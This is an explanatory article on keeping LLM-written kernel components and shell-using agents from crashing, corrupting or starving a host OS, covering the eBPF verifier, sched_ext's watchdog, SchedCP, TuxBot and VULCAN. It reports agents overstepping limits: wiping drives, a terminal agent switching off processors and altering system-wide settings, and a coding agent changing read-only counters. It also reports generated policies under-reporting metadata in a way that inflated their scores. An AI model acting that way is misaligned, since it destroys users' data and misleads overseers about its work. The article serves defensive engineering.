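# Keeping AI-generated system components from corrupting or crashing the host operating system

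## How generated code reaches an operating system, and what it can break

An operating system is the software that shares one machine's processor, memory and storage among the programs running on it. Specialists used to write all of its parts, but large language models, which produce text and code on request, now write some of them. In *Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote the Linux component that decides which program gets the processor next. Other models run commands on people's computers, where they install software, edit settings and delete files. In both cases the output acts on the host operating system, which is the operating system of the machine where the generated code runs. Protecting a host from faulty programs is a much older problem than language models, and the tools for it start with the way a processor separates the core of the operating system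 from everything else.

### Kernel space and user space

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It is the lowest layer of software on the machine and has full access to the hardware. Everything else runs in user space as processes, which are running programs with restricted rights. A process needs the kernel's permission to access another process's memory, the disk or the hardware settings.

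*The Kernel Abstraction*, a textbook chapter, explains the arrangement with a thought experiment. Suppose the kernel simulated every program one instruction at a time and checked each instruction first, for example to see whether it touched another program's memory or accessed the disk directly. This would be safe but very slow. Most instructions, such as adding two numbers, are harmless, so processors make the checks in hardware instead. A single bit records whether the processor is in user mode, where it checks each instruction before executing it, or kernel mode, where the checks are off.

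This depends on three hardware features. The processor does not execute dangerous instructions in user mode. It also blocks access to memory outside the process's own region. A timer periodically interrupts the running program, so the kernel regains control even if the program is stuck in an endless loop. To use anything beyond its own memory, a program makes a system call, a request that transfers control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. Arpaci-Dusseau's *Mechanism* lists opening files, creating processes and obtaining more memory among the services available through system calls.

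Separating user space from the kernel can limit the damage from an ordinary bug, such as a program trying to use an invalid memory address. In user space, according to Packt's *Linux Kernel Debugging*, the processor's memory management unit fails to translate the address and raises a fault, a handler in the kernel takes over, and the process typically receives a fatal signal. The process then ends, and other programs keep running.

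When kernel code makes the same mistake, there is no layer with higher privileges to clean up after it. Linux reports an "oops", its word for an error inside the kernel. Packt's *A kernel Oops and what it signifies* distinguishes this from a panic, which means that the system is unusable, though an oops can lead to one. What the kernel does after an oops depends partly on the `panic_on_oops` setting. According to the reference text reproduced in Sysctl Explorer's *panic_on_oops*, the kernel tries to continue if the value is 0 and panics immediately if it is 1, then reboots if the administrator has configured it to. Both settings have drawbacks, since a kernel that continues may be working with damaged data and a panic makes the system unusable.

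Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* states that if a driver running in kernel mode crashes, the entire Windows operating system crashes. (A driver is the code that operates a device such as a disk or a graphics card.) All kernel-mode code on Windows shares one address space, so nothing isolates a driver from the rest of the system. A driver that writes to a wrong but valid address can do something worse than crash the machine. The write succeeds and may damage data that belongs to another driver or to the operating system, and the machine may keep running for some time afterwards.

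Much of the operating system runs outside the kernel. The program that manages windows on the screen often runs as an ordinary process, and so do many background services. "System component" here means any code or configuration that the operating system depends on, inside or outside the kernel, from a driver to a boot setting.

### Ordinary user, root and kernel

User accounts, like processor modes, limit what a program can do. On Linux, a process that belongs to the administrator, known as root, bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks, while every other process is subject to all of them, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. Linux also splits root's power into units called capabilities, which an administrator can grant separately. One permits loading modules, which are pieces of code added to the running kernel. Others permit rebooting, ignoring file permissions, or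 exceeding disk quotas and resource limits. One capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that the manual's notes for kernel developers call it "the new root".

A program started by root runs in user mode, not in the kernel, so accessing an invalid memory address ends only that program. But root can load a module into the kernel, and any bugs in that module are then kernel bugs. Root can also overwrite the files the machine boots from.

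| Privilege level | What it makes possible | What a mistake can break |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Running programs; reading, changing and deleting the user's own files; asking the kernel for memory and processor time | All of that user's files and settings; the responsiveness of the whole machine, if no limit applies |
| User process with one added capability | One slice of root's power, such as rebooting or ignoring file permissions | Whatever the slice reaches, which for module loading includes the kernel |
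| Root | Changing any file, removing software, editing boot settings, stopping any process, lifting resource limits, loading kernel code | Every user's files, the installed system, the next start of the machine and, through loaded code, the kernel |
| Kernel | Any operation that the hardware offers, with no protection checks | Any data in memory or on disk; the running of the machine itself |

The top row is worse than it looks because the barrier between user and root protects the operating system from the user's programs, but doesn't protect the user's own documents from a faulty program running under that user's name. On a personal computer, the documents arguably need protection more, because anyone can reinstall an operating system, while the documents may exist nowhere else.

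### Crash, corruption and starvation

A crash stops the system because the kernel panics or locks up. Corruption leaves the machine running, but stored data such as a file, a setting or the boot configuration is wrong or missing. Starvation leaves programs and files intact but uses up the memory, processor time or disk space that other programs need. *The Kernel Abstraction* mentions that on a single-user machine one buggy application can slow the others until they appear to stall. The user can mistake this for a crash.

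Crashes, resource starvation and corruption differ in timing and in the rights they require. Crashing the kernel usually requires root access or code running inside the kernel. Starvation requires no special rights unless someone has set limits beforehand, for example with Linux's control groups (cgroups), which count and cap the resources of a set of processes. Corrupting a user's own files requires no special rights either, and the damage can stay hidden. A wrong boot setting has no effect until the next restart, which may be weeks later, when people have forgotten the change. One kind of harm can cause another. For example, a program that fills the disk may leave another program with a half-written file. Leaked passwords and keys are a separate problem, since the leak itself does not damage the host.

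### Loaded code and agents' commands

A model's output can reach the host as code that someone loads into the operating system, such as a driver, a kernel extension, or a startup script. The code is complete before it runs, so it can be inspected first. Once loaded, it runs without the model. Zheng and colleagues count this as an advantage for schedulers, because waiting for a model at every scheduling decision would be far too slow.

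A scheduler decides which task runs on which processor, and for how long. Linux comes with a general-purpose one, but an engineer whose machine mostly does one kind of work, such as compiling large programs, might ask a model for a scheduler that suits that work better. The sched_ext facility, which accepts schedulers written as small, automatically checked eBPF programs, lets Linux load the result while it is running. Suppose the generated scheduler always picks the longest job in the queue, which can be a sensible policy for a fixed batch of jobs. If long jobs keep arriving, it may never run a short one. The code contains no invalid address and breaks no memory rule, but if the neglected task handles the keyboard or the network, the machine can stop responding to its user. Linux limits the damage with a fallback, a default component that takes over when a generated one fails. Once a task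 that is ready to run has waited too long, sched_ext removes the generated scheduler and the standard one returns. Zheng and colleagues name crashes, lockups and starvation as the dangers that a safe design has to prevent.

An agent is a language model that acts on the host through tools, in repeated steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model emits a structured request, called a tool call, and an ordinary program, called the harness, executes it. The harness may first ask the user to approve the call. It then returns the result to the model, which issues the next call, and a session can go on for hundreds of rounds. Some tools, such as those for reading and writing files, are part of the harness. The most powerful tool is usually the shell, which runs any command the model sends, with the privileges of the user who started the session.

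With an agent, then, there is no finished program to examine. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) bases much of its argument on this difference. A classical program's behaviour follows from its text and inputs, whereas the same request to an agent can produce different sequences of actions, and nobody knows the length or course of a run in advance. The paper concludes that safety has to come from the underlying platform, because a prompt cannot enforce its instructions. It is a position paper and relies on other studies for its claim that models cannot reliably find their own mistakes. The conclusion holds even without that claim, because a model that rarely errs will still err sometimes over hundreds of commands, and a single mistaken deletion can be enough to damage the host.

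A user whose laptop disk is nearly full might ask an agent to free some space. The agent lists the largest directories and finds a browser cache, old logs and a folder named "data-old". The listing gives only names and sizes, so the agent can't tell from it whether "data-old" is a leftover or the only copy of somebody's thesis, and the model may well guess. If the agent runs with the user's rights, a wrong guess deletes that user's files. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents that wiped entire drives. With root's rights, the agent might also delete the working kernel along with old versions, and the laptop would then fail at its next start.

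Compressing the logs is more cautious than deleting them, but it may still fill the remaining disk space, because the agent must write the compressed copy before it removes the originals. An agent running as root can also use up the space that the ext2 file system keeps in reserve from ordinary users.

The two routes can also combine, when an agent with a shell and root access writes a scheduler and loads it without anyone else's involvement. Zheng and colleagues tried such an arrangement before designing their own system. They considered it unsafe because the agent required root access, could crash the machine while testing its code, and had no fallback mechanisms of its own.

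### Least privilege, and where engineers part ways

The standard remedy for excessive power is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975: every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions between privileged programs, so there are fewer unintended effects, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects that a privilege has caused trouble. Linux's capabilities apply the principle to root, and *The Kernel Abstraction* applies the same reasoning to the kernel: a bug in the window system would be worse if it could corrupt the disk, so the window system is better off outside the kernel.

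Generated code strains the principle in two ways. The scheduler needs very broad permissions, which are clear in advance, because it has to make decisions for every task it manages. The agent on the laptop needs very little access, but nobody can say beforehand to what. Its user cannot list the files it may delete, because finding them is the agent's task. Steinder and Franke argue more generally that when an agent discovers what it needs as it works, nobody can fix its permissions at deployment.

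Engineers try to protect the operating system from generated code in five ways. Some check the code before it runs and have the kernel reject whatever fails the check. Others restrict the model to choosing among operations that people have already written and tested. Some isolate the code in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, or in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which its owner can discard after a crash. Permission systems have a rule or a person decide whether to allow each action. Other systems let the code make changes, but keep them separate from the real files or save earlier states that the system can return to.

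Supporters of these approaches disagree on four points. A check can establish that a scheduler will not touch forbidden memory, but they dispute how much it also shows about whether every task will get its turn. Engineers differ over whether killing a program that reaches its memory limit does less harm than slowing it down. Sandboxes, rules and approval prompts can work as designed and still fail in daily use if they obstruct legitimate work so often that people switch them off or approve everything unread. Restoring a saved state of the disk can bring back a deleted folder but cannot recall an email the agent has sent, so the case for undoing mistakes depends on how many of an agent's actions cannot be reversed this way.

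## The case for checking generated code before the kernel runs it

Kernel developers review each other's code by reading it. Supporters of automatic checking want a program to review generated code instead, and to give the same result regardless of who or what wrote the code. The quality of the model then matters much less for safety, because nonsense or code that would crash the machine never runs if it fails the check.

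Human review also stops being practical when a model writes programs in bulk. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, which has a model write many versions of a policy, scores them, and shows the model the best ones as examples for the next round. One search went through 500 versions to find a single cache policy (the rule that decides which stored items to discard when space runs short). PolicySmith passes each version to an automatic checker rather than a person, and sends the checker's error messages back to the model.

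Zheng and colleagues took a similar approach with SchedCP, which they designed after testing an unsupervised agent. They assume the model may make careless mistakes and rely on the interface around it to prevent disasters.

Checking suits code that someone loads into the kernel, but it is much less useful against an agent's shell commands, which arrive one at a time.

### What the eBPF verifier checks

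Linux already has a checker of this kind, the eBPF verifier. eBPF loads small programs into the running kernel, but only after the verifier has examined them. These programs consist of simple instructions that work on a few registers, each holding one number, and on a small area of temporary memory called the stack.

The verifier works much like the simulated kernel in *The Kernel Abstraction*, but it checks each program only once, at load time, for all the values the program might encounter. A program that passes can run as native machine code without a check before each instruction.

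The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes a two-step check. The verifier first examines which instructions can follow which, and rejects a program if it contains instructions that no path can reach. Until Linux 5.3, it also rejected any program with a loop, according to eBPF Docs, a reference site for eBPF programmers. Since then, it has accepted loops that it can show will end.

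The verifier then starts at the first instruction and simulates each instruction along the possible paths through the program, recording the type of value each register holds. At the start, register 1 holds a pointer (a memory address) to the program's input. If the program copies register 1 into register 2, register 2 also holds a valid pointer. If the program adds the pointer to itself, the verifier treats the result as only a number, because the sum of two addresses is not a meaningful address, and rejects any attempt to access memory through it. The verifier also rejects any attempt to read a register that the program has never written.

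The verifier also tracks the range of possible values. A byte loaded from memory lies between 0 and 255, so if the program multiplies it by 14, the upper limit becomes 3,570. Comparisons narrow the range. If the program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the minimum is 9 on the branch where the test succeeds and the maximum is 8 on the other.

These records let the verifier judge memory accesses without running the program. Every read or write must go through a valid pointer and stay inside that pointer's region. A program may read a part of the stack only after writing to it. Some pointers must also be tested before use. For instance, a lookup in one of eBPF's shared tables returns a pointer to the entry, or null if no entry exists. The kernel documentation gives an example of a program that the verifier rejects because it tests for null but then writes through the pointer whether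 or not it is null. Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault, since the entry may always exist on the developer's machine.

The verifier also checks calls into the kernel. Each type of eBPF program may call only certain kernel functions, and the verifier checks the arguments against the function's requirements. If a program obtains a reference to a network socket, it must release that reference before it ends. Failing to release it would not cause an immediate crash, but it would leave an unused resource allocated in the kernel.

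Termination is harder, because no checker can determine for every program whether it will stop. Alden (2025) explains in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions* that the verifier has to assume a program runs too long unless it can prove otherwise, and that it will not process more than one million instructions. This limit counts the instructions the verifier processes during its analysis, so a short program can exceed it. For example, a 20-instruction loop that runs up to 100 times, with a few branches inside, uses up a few thousand. Programs from unprivileged users also cannot be longer than 4,096 instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*.

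If the verifier followed every path separately, it would quickly reach its limit of one million checked instructions, because thirty independent yes-or-no tests in a row produce more than a billion paths. It therefore stores the states it has already accepted at a given instruction. The verifier skips the rest of a new path if the path reaches that instruction in a state that an accepted one covers, for example with a pointer that has at least as many safe bytes after it.

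The verifier rejects some harmless programs and can have bugs, but programs must be shown to be safe before the kernel runs them, which is a sensible rule for model-generated code.

### A program that fails and then passes

The kernel documentation illustrates bounds checking with a program that reads a network packet. An Ethernet packet begins with a 14-byte header, and the last two bytes of the header, numbers 12 and 13 counting from zero, identify what kind of data follows. A first attempt at reading them might look like this, in simplified notation:

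```
1: r3 = start of the packet
2: r0 = the two bytes at r3 + 12
3: exit
```

The program would work on a normal packet, but it never checks that the packet is at least 14 bytes long. On a shorter packet, line 2 would read memory outside the packet. After line 1, the verifier records r3 as a packet pointer with zero bytes that are safe to read. Because line 2 needs 14, the verifier rejects the program and reports an invalid access to the packet.

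The corrected program compares the packet's length with what it needs before reading:

| Line | Instruction | What the verifier records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r4 = end of the packet | r4 marks the end of the packet |
| 2 | r3 = start of the packet | r3 is a packet pointer with 0 safe bytes |
| 3 | r5 = r3 | r5 is a copy of r3 |
| 4 | r5 = r5 + 14 | r5 points 14 bytes past the start |
| 5 | if r5 > r4, go to line 8 | On the path to line 6, r3 has 14 safe bytes; on the path to line 8, it still has 0 |
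| 6 | r0 = the two bytes at r3 + 12 | Bytes 12 and 13 lie within the 14 safe bytes, so the read is valid |
| 7 | exit | r0 has a value, as the rules require at exit |
| 8 | r0 = 0 | No packet data read on this path |
| 9 | exit | r0 has a value here too |

Both paths are safe and the verifier accepts the program. Programmers would normally use C, where the whole correction is one line that returns early if the header would extend past the end of the packet.

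Small changes would break it again. If line 4 added 13 instead of 14, the comparison would guarantee only bytes 0 to 12, and the read on line 6 would go one byte too far. If line 8 were missing, short packets would reach the exit with no value in r0, which is also an error. A model or a tired programmer can make either mistake in code that looks right.

The comparison on line 5 is part of the program and runs every time a packet arrives. The verifier only checks that the comparison is present and sufficient; it doesn't repair anything. If the comparison is missing or insufficient, the error message identifies the instruction and the register, which gives a model something specific to fix.

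### How often generated code passes

In *KEN*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) were the first to connect a language model to the eBPF verifier, so that people would not have to write eBPF by hand. Users described a kernel extension in English, such as a request to display every command run in the bash shell. A model wrote the program, and a model also wrote the conditions that should hold before and after each kernel function the program used. A symbolic execution engine, which analyses a program for whole classes of inputs at once, checked the program against those conditions, and then the eBPF verifier checked it. After any failure, the model received an error message and tried again, up to three attempts by default.

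KEN produced correct programs for 80% of the test prompts, compared with 30% for a model without the rest of the system. Manual inspection found only one program (2.5% of cases) that passed every check but didn't do what the prompt asked. The extra stages were necessary because the verifier has no access to the user's request, so it can't check whether a safe program fulfills it. But since a model also wrote the conditions, a misreading of the task could in principle have affected both the program and the conditions used to judge it. The same four researchers presented the system at a 2024 workshop under a new name, Kgent.

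PolicySmith gives a more recent count on a task with more at stake, congestion control, where the kernel decides how much data a sender may have in transit before it waits for confirmation. A limit that is too low slows the connection, and one that is too high makes packets pile up in queues along the way. In Dwivedula and colleagues' design, people wrote a kernel module with the necessary scaffolding, and the model supplied only the function that computes the new limit from inputs such as the previous limit, the amount of data in transit and a short history of the connection. The function ran as an eBPF program attached to the module, so every candidate had to pass the verifier first.

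Of 100 candidates, 63 passed on the first attempt, another 19 passed after the model saw the error messages, and 18 never passed. The most common faults were floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractions, which kernel code is not allowed to use) and divisions without a check that the divisor isn't zero. The missing zero checks matter more for safety, because a division by zero in an ordinary kernel module, which no verifier checks, raises a fault inside the kernel.

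For the cache policies, 92% of candidates compiled on the first attempt. This figure and the 63% for congestion-control code measure different things. The cache policies ran in a simulator as ordinary programs and only had to compile. The congestion-control code had to pass the verifier and also follow conventions that are much rarer in the code models are trained on. The gap between the figures is therefore not the share of generated kernel code that is dangerous, since a program that uses floating-point arithmetic is unusable in the kernel but would not necessarily have corrupted anything.

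Supporters of checking do not see the 18 failures as much of a problem. PolicySmith's eight cache searches cost a total of about $7 in model fees, so throwing away a fifth of the candidates wastes little money.

The candidates that passed the verifier are more worrying. On an emulated network link, some used 98% of the available capacity and others only 23%, while average queuing delays ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds. A machine running one of the worst would not crash, but its connection would be very slow, and its owner would see no error message explaining why.

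### How sched_ext removes a failing scheduler

The same gap is more serious for a scheduler, because every program on the machine may depend on it. A scheduler for sched_ext consists of short functions that the kernel calls when, for example, a task wakes up or a processor runs out of work. The verifier can establish that each function ends and touches only permitted memory, but a task can still wait forever if none of the functions ever picks it to run.

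How easily a generated scheduler can stall a task depends on where it keeps its tasks. Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* describes one global queue and a local queue for each processor. When a processor needs a task, it checks its local queue, then the global queue, and calls the generated scheduler's function only if both are empty. A simple scheduler can put every task in the global queue and leave the rest to the kernel. More complex schedulers keep tasks in their own queues or data structures and must keep track of every task in them, because any task they lose will stall.

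To catch this, sched_ext has a watchdog, which the kernel developer Tejun Heo describes in the patch that introduced it. The kernel records when each task becomes ready to run. The watchdog periodically scans the waiting tasks, and if one has waited too long, the kernel aborts the generated scheduler. A separate check on the processor's regular timer tick detects whether the watchdog itself is stuck. Heo's sample output shows a scheduler failing after `dbus-daemon`, a background service that passes messages between programs, had not run for 6.478 seconds.

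The time limit is 30 seconds by default. According to eBPF Docs' *Struct ops sched_ext_ops*, a scheduler can set a shorter limit for itself but not a longer one, so a model can't write a scheduler that exempts itself from the limit.

The kernel removes the scheduler if a task stalls, if the kernel detects an internal error, if the program that loaded the scheduler ends, or if someone presses the key combination SysRq-S. All tasks then go back to Linux's standard scheduler. During the changeover, the kernel gives every task short turns of 5 milliseconds by default and spreads the tasks across the processors, so the machine doesn't depend on the failing scheduler. The kernel also prints debugging information, which a model could use for its next attempt.

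According to the Linux kernel documentation, the system keeps its integrity whatever the loaded scheduler does. This strong promise is plausible largely because a bad scheduling decision wastes time but doesn't alter files. Returning to the standard scheduler therefore undoes nearly all the harm, whereas removing a faulty disk driver wouldn't restore the files it had corrupted.

The watchdog's default limit of 30 seconds is still long. A scheduler that makes each task wait 25 seconds for its turn never triggers it, even though the machine would be too slow for most people to use. An engineer can reduce the risk by setting a shorter limit, or by using an option that hands over only the tasks that have explicitly asked for sched_ext. With that option, the standard scheduler keeps all other tasks and takes precedence, so a poor generated scheduler can delay the batch job it was meant for but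 not the handling of keyboard input.

The functions that sched_ext offers to schedulers also have no stability guarantee and may change between kernel versions. A scheduler that worked well before an upgrade may need changes after it, and a model that learned from older examples may write code for an interface that no longer exists.

### SchedCP

Zheng and colleagues built SchedCP to combine the verifier and sched_ext with further checks. They first tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unaided. They gave it an empty folder, full permissions and an instruction to write a FIFO ("first in, first out") scheduler in eBPF. A FIFO scheduler runs tasks in the order they arrive. It is about the easiest scheduler to write, and the kernel documentation includes a working one as its minimal example.

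One of three attempts to have the model write a scheduler succeeded. It took 33 minutes, 221 calls to the model, more than 15 rounds of revision and about $6. The paper estimates that an expert would need 5 minutes. Another attempt ended after 6 minutes with pseudo-code, which can't be run, and the third produced a tool for observing schedulers instead of a scheduler. Even the successful version performed worse than Linux's standard scheduler on some workloads.

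Because the agent had root access, a mistake in any of its commands could have damaged the machine before the verifier checked any code. The kernel provides a fallback for schedulers running under sched_ext, so the paper's complaint about a missing fallback presumably refers to problems the watchdog doesn't cover, such as a scheduler that only slows the machine.

Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and 2025 results for coding agents go out of date quickly. The trial is more useful for showing what can go wrong when an agent is free to load the code it writes.

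SchedCP lets the model decide what to optimise and write or select a scheduler, but controls how the model observes the system and what reaches the kernel. It gives the model summaries of the machine's performance, a library of existing schedulers with notes on what each is good for, and a pipeline that validates new code. The model can read files, build applications and run measuring tools inside a sandbox.

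A new scheduler goes through the pipeline in this order:

1. The kernel's eBPF verifier checks memory safety and termination.
2. A separate analysis, specific to schedulers, examines the code for faults in its logic, such as starvation or unfair treatment of some tasks.
3. The scheduler runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, where SchedCP tests whether it works correctly and how fast it is.
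4. If the tests succeed, SchedCP issues a signed token that authorises deployment.
5. The scheduler goes into use as a canary deployment, which means a limited trial under close monitoring. If performance gets worse, an automatic "circuit breaker" reverses the change.

The agent no longer needs root, because it can request a deployment by presenting the token as proof that the code has passed its checks. The canary stage covers cases that virtual machine tests are likely to miss, because real workloads change over the day and test workloads usually don't. The kernel's watchdog removes a scheduler when a task has stopped getting any processor time, whereas the canary stage's circuit breaker can act when every task still runs but performance is poor.

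The researchers built sched-agent on top of SchedCP, dividing the work among four specialised agents. One describes the workload, another plans, a third writes and submits the code, and the last records how it performed. The planning agent first considers adjusting an existing scheduler, then modifying one or putting together a new one.

The performance results are good. Compiling the Linux kernel on an 86-core server went 1.63 times as fast as with the standard scheduler after the agent's first choice, and 1.79 times as fast after further refinement. On schbench, a benchmark for schedulers, the first choice did worse than the standard scheduler. After three rounds of refinement the agent reached 1.60 times the throughput and a P99 latency 2.11 times better. (P99 latency is the delay that 99 out of 100 requests stay below, so it reflects the slowest cases that users regularly notice.)

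However, both results came from schedulers that people had already written. The agent only picked the right one, which is useful but involves no generated code in the kernel. The evidence on newly written schedulers comes from eight batch workloads, each with 39 short tasks and one long one. The agent wrote a scheduler that runs the longest job first, so that the long task doesn't start last and delay the end of the batch, and this reduced average latency by 20%.

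Generation also became about 13 times cheaper, at $0.45 and 2.5 minutes per workload. This compares sched-agent with the single successful run of the unaided trial, which started from an empty folder, while sched-agent could draw on a library of working schedulers.

Zheng and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and say it still needs a complete benchmark. They used two machines and one main model, Claude Opus 4, and averaged three runs for each case. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet, failed to classify the batch workloads.

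The more important gap for host safety is that the evaluation measures speed and cost but hardly tests the pipeline. The paper reports that every experiment ended with a working configuration or program, but not how many candidates each stage rejected, whether the circuit breaker ever had to act, or how large a slowdown would trigger it. It also describes the starvation analysis only in outline, so it is unclear how the analysis handles the longest-job-first scheduler, which is safe only if long jobs don't keep arriving. If the analysis rejected every policy capable of starvation, it would have rejected this scheduler, the best new one in the paper. To accept it, the analysis must account for the batch being finite, which is a property of the workload and doesn't appear in the code. A direct test would feed the pipeline schedulers with known faults and count how many reach the canary stage,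 but the paper reports no such test.

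## The case for letting the model choose among fixed operations

SchedCP needs five stages of checks because the model may write almost anything. Some engineers prefer designs in which people write and test the operations, and the model only selects, orders or ranks them. A model that misinterprets its task can still choose badly, but it can't write to a wrong memory address unless one of the available operations does.

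The main argument for fixed operations is that people can carefully review a few dozen of them, whereas they can't review every program a model might generate. Whatever reviewers establish about an operation then holds every time any model, current or future, uses it.

### From single settings to free code

Engineers can make the interface between model and system narrow or wide:

| Interface | What the model supplies | What this adds | What can go wrong |
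|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Values for approved settings | Existing components adapt to the workload | Valid values combine badly and slow the machine |
| Ranking | A score or a number that trusted code acts on | New policies, such as a new rule for what to discard | Poor or unfair decisions |
| Composing | A sequence of prepared operations and their arguments | New procedures, without new kernel code | A permitted operation acts on the wrong object, or a combination exposes a bug nobody tested for |
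| Free code or a shell | A whole program or command | Anything the privileges allow | All of the above, plus memory errors, endless loops and changes unrelated to the task |

Damage is also harder to notice when the model isn't limited to fixed operations. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents with shell access, introduces the term "harmful success" for a run in which the agent completes a harmless task but also causes damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The user sees that the task succeeded and has little reason to look for damage.

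### Tuning settings

Linux has more than 1,200 settings that an administrator can change while the system runs, such as how long a task may use a processor before another gets a turn. In *TuxBot*, Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues (2026) let a model adjust up to 41 of them to speed up a running service.

In TuxBot, the model returns a structured reply with the names of settings and their new values, but never changes a setting directly. An ordinary program, the validator, accepts only settings on the session's approved list, checks that each value is allowed and writes the accepted values to the kernel. If a write fails, the previous configuration stays in place. TuxBot restores the original settings when the session ends.

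The researchers also tried an agent with a terminal on a database workload. The agent switched off processors, changed the system-wide performance profile, replaced the scheduler for disk requests and made large changes to the limit on how much unsaved data Linux may keep in memory. Raising that limit can make a database faster, but more data is lost if the power fails. The paper mentions this trial only briefly and doesn't report how often the agent made such changes.

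A list of approved settings doesn't prevent every problem, because values that are fine individually can be harmful together. Liargkovas and colleagues demonstrate this with MLOS, a conventional optimiser that treats each setting as an independent number. They ran it on Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. P99 latency rose from 1.43 milliseconds after 10 seconds to 68 milliseconds by 25 seconds, because MLOS had combined very aggressive polling for network packets with a long turn for each task. Later it set the processor's minimum speed to 70% and its maximum to 10%. Throughput stayed close to normal at that point, so an operator who watched only the number of requests served would have missed the problem.

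One extra rule could reject a minimum above a maximum, but Liargkovas and colleagues argue that engineers can't write rules for every bad combination, because there are too many and they depend on the hardware and the workload. To avoid such combinations, TuxBot relies on the model's general knowledge of what the settings mean. In the main evaluation, all the tuners changed settings through the same validated path. The conventional tuners still slowed two of the 13 workloads so much that they didn't recover during the session. TuxBot avoided this and improved performance by 72.5% overall compared with the default settings. Even with those two workloads excluded, performance was worse than with the defaults in about one in six of TuxBot's five-second measurement windows during tuning.

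The validator keeps the model away from files and kernel memory whatever the model proposes, but the speed of the service still depends on how well the model chooses. Restoring a setting may not help immediately, because delayed requests can remain queued after the cause has gone.

*TuneAgent* (Lin, Lin et al., 2025) also restricts a model to valid configuration changes and rewards it during training for correct ones. Such a reward can make invalid proposals rarer, but ruling them out requires a constraint outside the model.

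Zheng and colleagues object that tuning limits the search to options engineers have already thought of. This is a fair criticism, since no values for the standard scheduler's settings would turn it into the longest-job-first scheduler that sched-agent wrote.

### What a narrow choice costs

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) measures this loss. Dwivedula and Saxena, who also worked on PolicySmith, returned to the problem of which stored object a cache should discard. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write policies for a cache simulator, then compared them on ten recorded workloads with FIFO, which discards the object that entered the cache first.

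With free code, the model wrote the entire policy, including the code that stores extra data (metadata) about each object. Every policy must declare how many bytes of metadata it keeps per object, so that the simulator can count them against the cache's capacity. Over fifty search iterations, several programs, including the best-scoring one, declared 16 bytes but used up to 40. The simulator then let in more objects than the cache had room for, which inflated the scores. Because the search shows the model the best-scoring programs as examples, an error that raises the score is likely to spread to later programs.

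In an operating system, the same error would use unbudgeted memory. With ten million objects, 24 undeclared bytes per object add up to 240 megabytes.

The researchers also gave a coding agent access to the simulator's source code and had it write ten policies. Four of them changed counters that a policy may only read. Another bug was a double free, which releases the same piece of memory twice and can corrupt memory. The tests didn't catch it because they covered only one of the simulator's two ways of removing an object.

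In the narrow version, an existing policy picked eight candidates and the generated function only chose which of them to discard. The researchers tried this with FIFO and with LRU, which discards the object that has gone unused the longest.

| What the model wrote | Faults found | Best policy's improvement over FIFO |
|---|---|---|
| Free code, fifty iterations | Several programs under-reported their metadata | 1.2% to 13.66%, after manual repair |
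| Free code by a coding agent, ten programs | Four changed read-only counters, one had a double free | 0.2% to 23% |
| A choice among eight LRU candidates | No execution-safety violations | 0.05% to 7.76% |
| A choice among eight FIFO candidates | No execution-safety violations | 0.01% to 0.19% |

The narrow interface produced no execution-safety violations (crashes, memory errors, memory leaks or programs that never end), but it also removed nearly all of the benefit. Plain LRU, with no generated code, already improves on FIFO by 0.04% to 7.53%, so the model's contribution was tiny. This makes sense, because the best object to discard can't be chosen if it isn't among the eight candidates.

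The exact figures for free code are less certain because an appendix to the same paper gives different ones. It lists under-reporting in all fifty programs and an improvement of 3% to 5.1% before repair. For the coding agent, it gives 36.4% to 46.8%. The paper doesn't explain the differences. In both versions, free code performed better than the narrow choice and contained faults that testing alone didn't reveal.

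### Ranking in a restricted language

Vulcan, which Dwivedula and colleagues built next, gives the model a wider interface but still does not let it write unrestricted code. It is based on the observation that many operating system decisions take one of two forms. VALUE decisions produce a number, such as a processor's speed or the amount of data a sender may have in transit. RANK decisions put candidates in order, for example to choose which object to discard or which task to run next. The model writes the function that computes the number or the score, while human-written code gathers the inputs and acts on the result.

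For a cache, the generated function might add an object's last access time to ten times its number of accesses. An object last used at time 1,000 and accessed twice scores 1,020. Another, last used at time 950 but accessed 20 times, scores 1,150. Trusted code then discards the object with the lowest score, which is the first one, even though it was used more recently. If this is a mistake, the cache has to fetch the object again, which takes time but loses no data.

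Unlike the choice among eight, this function can rank every object in the cache. It can also use history, such as a moving average or a percentile, through prepared components called listeners. The model chooses which listeners to attach, but people wrote the code that stores and updates the data. The generated function keeps no data of its own, so many of the errors in the free-code experiment cannot occur.

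The model writes its function in Anvil, a small language that has arithmetic, conditions and loops with a fixed bound, but no pointers, arrays, memory allocation or recursion. Because Anvil has no pointers, a compiler only needs to check that a program follows the grammar, whereas the eBPF verifier has to work out whether each program uses its pointers safely. Every valid Anvil program is free of memory errors and leaks and is certain to end, as long as any outside functions it calls, including the listeners, have the same properties.

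Like the eBPF verifier's checks, these guarantees don't rule out starvation. Dwivedula and colleagues list CPU scheduling among the tasks suitable for RANK, but they didn't test it. A host that used a generated scheduler would still need something like sched_ext's watchdog.

The performance results suggest that the interface in the earlier experiment was narrower than necessary. The clearest comparison with unrestricted search comes from a scheduler that decides when a cloud job should use cheap machines that the provider can reclaim at short notice. With the same search budget, Vulcan's scheduler saved 1.7 times as much money as the one from unrestricted search. The researchers think this may be because the model had less irrelevant code to explore. With several cloud regions, however, Vulcan's scheduler saved about 7% less than the one from unrestricted search.

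The interface also limits the policies that version can express. A VALUE function decides whether to move the job before a RANK function chooses the destination, so the scheduler can't treat a particularly attractive region as a reason to move it.

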